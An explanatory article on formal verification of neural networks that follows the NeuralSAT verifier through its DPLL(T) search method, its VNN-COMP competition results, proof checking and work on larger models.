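Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and usually applies ReLU to the sum. A property is a claim that for every input in a given region, the network's output meets a given condition. One well-known set of test problems uses ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. A typical property is that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the output stays below a given threshold. Another common kind of property is local robustness to small changes in an input.

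These networks have no loops, so a verifier doesn't need loop invariants. They are still hard to verify because each ReLU has two cases, active and inactive. If we knew which neurons were active, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and a standard solver could quickly find its largest value. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network. The problem is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

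SMT solvers often cope well with the same kind of explosion. Two verifiers from 2017, Planet and Reluplex, therefore treated a network as a set of constraints for an SMT solver. To limit the number of combinations, they handled whether each neuron was active or inactive inside the arithmetic part of the solver. In *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer argue that this approach gave up the techniques that make SMT solvers fast, above all learning from dead ends. They designed NeuralSAT to bring those techniques back.

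### How the search works

NeuralSAT follows DPLL(T), the standard search method inside SMT solvers. It gives each ReLU neuron a true/false variable, true for active and false for inactive, and looks for a combination that would allow a violation of the property:

1. **Decide.** It picks a neuron and guesses whether it is active.
2. **Propagate.** It works out which other neurons the guess settles, given the rules it has learned so far.
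3. **Bound.** It calculates a limit on the output for all inputs that fit the current settings. This step, called abstraction, replaces each undecided ReLU with straight-line limits. The result covers every output the network can produce and perhaps some that it can't. The same calculation may show that further neurons can only be active or only inactive.
4. **Learn and backtrack.** If the limit rules out a violation, the current settings are a dead end, or *conflict*. NeuralSAT records a rule, called a clause, that forbids the settings responsible. It then undoes its guesses back to an earlier point and continues.

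If a conflict occurs and no guess is left to undo, NeuralSAT has proved the property. If it settles every neuron and a violation is still possible, it reports a counterexample.

A network with one input and two neurons illustrates the method (it doesn't come from the papers):

```
h1 = ReLU(x)
h2 = ReLU(x - 0.5)
y  = h1 - 2*h2
```

The task is to prove that y is at most 0.6 whenever x is between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5, but the verifier isn't given this value.

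It begins with no neuron settled. Between −1 and 1, h1 never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and h2 is never less than 0 or less than x − 0.5. So y is at most (x + 1)/2 when x is 0.5 or less, and falls after that. The limit is therefore 0.75, which is too high to prove the property. The line is too generous in the middle, since it allows h1 to be 0.75 at x = 0.5, where it is really 0.5. (The max-plus shapes that Nguyen planned to use would fit ReLU exactly.) The rest of the search goes as follows:

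| Settings | What follows | Limit on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 | 0.75 | undecided, so guess that h1 is inactive |
| h1 inactive | x ≤ 0, so h2 is inactive too | 0 | conflict, so learn "h1 is active" |
| h1 active | x ≥ 0 and h1 = x | 0.5 | conflict with no guess left, so the property is proved |

Two neurons have four combinations, but NeuralSAT only had to guess once. In a big network, it can skip many more combinations. For example, if a violation is impossible whenever neuron 12 is active and neuron 40 is inactive, the clause "12 is inactive or 40 is active" removes a quarter of all combinations.

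Early guesses can also leave a search stuck in an unpromising area. NeuralSAT then restarts with no guesses but keeps the clauses it has learned. Duong and colleagues report that clause learning and restarts together let it verify 53% more problems on one difficult benchmark (a set of related test problems). This is the best evidence for their central idea, because NeuralSAT's overall results also depend on other techniques. For example, it runs attack algorithms before the search to try to find a counterexample quickly. For networks with few inputs, it divides the input range instead of guessing about neurons.

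### Neuron stability

A neuron is *stable* if it is always active, or always inactive, for every input still under consideration. In the example, both neurons are unstable when x runs from −1 to 1. If x ran only from 0.6 to 1, both would always be active, y would equal 1 − x, and no guessing would be needed. The straight-line limits are often too loose to show that a neuron is stable, so in 2024 Duong, Dong Xu, Nguyen and Dwyer added a step that sets up a more exact optimisation problem to check. Each neuron found to be stable halves the number of combinations left. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer report in *NeuralSAT*, their 2025 paper on the tool, that the step takes fewer than 100 lines of code. The 2024 version also explores both settings of a neuron in parallel and shares learned clauses between the branches.

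Nguyen and Linhan Li used the same idea in reverse to make harder test problems. Their tool, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function with fewer stable neurons. VNN-COMP adopted the resulting problems as a benchmark. In 2026, NeuralSAT solved 108 of the 120 problems, while the two leading verifiers solved all of them.

### The competition record

VNN-COMP runs all verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and an "unknown" or a timeout scores nothing. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best verifier on it gets 100, and add up the scores. α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a group of American and German universities, has won every year since 2021.

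NeuralSAT entered the VNN-COMP verification competition in 2023, came fourth and won an award for new participants. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) puts it last of eight in the main table, with a score of 0, but notes that it had lost points for correct answers in an unexpected format. In the corrected ranking it came second, with 1113.1 points against 1200.0 for α,β-CROWN.

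Duong and colleagues later reran the 2024 problems with an improved version of NeuralSAT, which proved 1,296 properties and found 981 counterexamples, against 1,298 and 982 for α,β-CROWN. They stress that NeuralSAT used the same settings throughout, while the α,β-CROWN team had adjusted an average of ten settings per benchmark. With default settings, the share of problems α,β-CROWN solved fell from 100% to 61% on ACAS Xu and from 98% to 0% on a benchmark for indoor robot vision. Not needing this tuning is an advantage for users who aren't experts. But the NeuralSAT team had already seen these problems when they improved their tool, so the near tie probably overstates its performance.

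NeuralSAT was second again in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it fell to fourth out of thirteen. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give these scores for the main track:

| Place | Verifier | Score | Answers counted as wrong |
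|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 94 |

Nguyen co-authored both the 2025 and 2026 reports, as did members of several rival teams. The organisers publish the results and scoring scripts, so outsiders can check the ranking.

The 94 wrong answers reduced NeuralSAT's score to 0 on two benchmarks. If it had answered "unknown" each time, it would have finished third, with about 1,866 points. Ladner and colleagues don't say what caused the wrong answers, and their count combines false proofs with counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check.

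Of the 94, 86 were on safeNLP, which tests small networks that classify sentences, for instance by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The most likely cause is a rule change. Earlier competitions allowed for rounding errors by accepting counterexamples that broke the constraints by a tiny margin, but in 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the permitted region. The results fit this explanation. In the team's own rerun of the 2024 problems, NeuralSAT found 648 counterexamples on safeNLP. In 2026 it got credit for only 573, but adding the 86 wrong answers gives 659, close to the 662 that the two leaders found. Another verifier, nnenum, had 54 wrong answers on safeNLP in 2026, after only two on the whole main track in 2024. If this explanation is right, most of NeuralSAT's 86 wrong answers broke the constraints only slightly, and it could have avoided them by checking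 its counterexamples more strictly.

The other eight are more worrying. They were on SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team designed to expose false proofs by hiding counterexamples where the usual attacks won't find them. Their own verifier's only wrong answer was also on this benchmark. But NeuralSAT made no mistakes on a benchmark of 100 logic puzzles with known answers.

The two reports list the same version identifier for NeuralSAT, which suggests that the team entered an unchanged tool in 2026 and that others overtook it. But this is weak evidence, because teams sometimes leave old details in their entries. For example, the 2024 and 2025 reports list the same identifier for two different repositories of a verifier called CORA.

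Vibecheck's result is the most striking. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines mostly known techniques, so its success doesn't mean those techniques were easy to invent. But NeuralSAT's team argued in 2025 that careful engineering matters perhaps as much as new ideas in this field. An AI agent can now supply much of that engineering, so a research group that wants to stay ahead may have to rely more on its ideas.

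### Checking the proofs

A user can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it. A verdict of "proved" is much harder to check. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that it normally comes with no evidence, so the user has to trust a program of more than 20,000 lines.

That trust can be misplaced even when the verifier's own code is correct. In 2024 the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, was reporting false proofs for some image-recognition networks. Brix and colleagues explain that the error arose in Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program that NeuralSAT also uses, and that Gurobi could report that no counterexample existed when there should have been one.

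The competition can't reliably catch such errors, because nobody knows the right answer to many of the problems. On the same image-recognition benchmark in 2026, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at this task, but the benchmark's designers had removed most of the properties with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" could also have got full marks.

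One remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes such proofs as trees. Each branch is a choice between cases, and each end point contains the calculation that rules out a violation. The proof for the two-neuron example would branch once, on whether h1 is active, with a limit of 0 on one side and 0.5 on the other. The checker only needs to confirm that the branches cover every case and that the calculation at each end point is right. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its guesses or when it restarted, so errors in those parts can't produce a false proof that passes.

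The NeurIPS 2025 paper by Duong and colleagues applies this remedy to "proved" results. Ladner and colleagues cite it among the work that makes requiring a proof with every such result a realistic long-term goal for the competition.

The main drawback is the size of the proofs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), from another group, describes them as extremely large, which uses up memory and slows down the checker. Its best method removed steps that the final argument didn't need, shrinking proofs by 37% to 82% on average and cutting checking time by 30% to 88%. However, Isac and colleagues explain that a method that always gave short proofs may be impossible, and would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

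Checkers can have errors too. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that Marabou's own checker uses rounded arithmetic, as the verifier does. They recommend writing checkers in languages that allow exact calculation and a formal proof that the checker is sound, and other researchers have already built such a checker for Marabou's proofs. Even then, an output very close to the limit may still cross it in practice, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while a computer rounds at every step.

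### Larger networks and new properties

A second NeurIPS 2025 paper, by Duong, David Shriver, Nguyen and Dwyer, addresses large networks with *assume-guarantee reasoning*, a method from software verification that splits a system into parts and proves them separately. For example, one might prove that the first half of a network sends every permitted input into some region R, then prove that the second half's output is safe, assuming only that its input lies in R. Each proof involves fewer neurons than the whole network. The difficulty is choosing R. It must be large enough for the first proof to succeed, but if it includes values that the first half never produces, the second proof may fail even though the property is true. R plays much the same role as a loop invariant in a program, so the problem is familiar to Nguyen.

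In 2026 the group also published papers on "structural robustness" and on robustness to "dual perturbations". These papers cover properties beyond the standard robustness problems that most competition benchmarks use.

ZonoGPT, which Duong, Thanh Le and Nguyen released in September, is the most ambitious of the 2026 projects. It is a step towards a new form of abstraction for large GPT models, the type of network behind most chatbots. These models are built from transformers, which multiply neurons' values together and use smooth functions as well as simple ones like ReLU, so a verifier can't reduce them to linear formulas just by fixing which neurons are active.

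Competition results indicate how much progress is still needed. The transformers in the image-recognition benchmark have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), whereas large language models have billions. In 2026, NeuralSAT proved 63 of the benchmark's 200 properties, which concern tiny changes to small pictures. It did much better on a conventional image network with 138 million parameters, solving 15 of 18 problems, though some of those problems allow changes to only a single pixel. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends at least as much on the type of network and the size of the input region as on the number of parameters.
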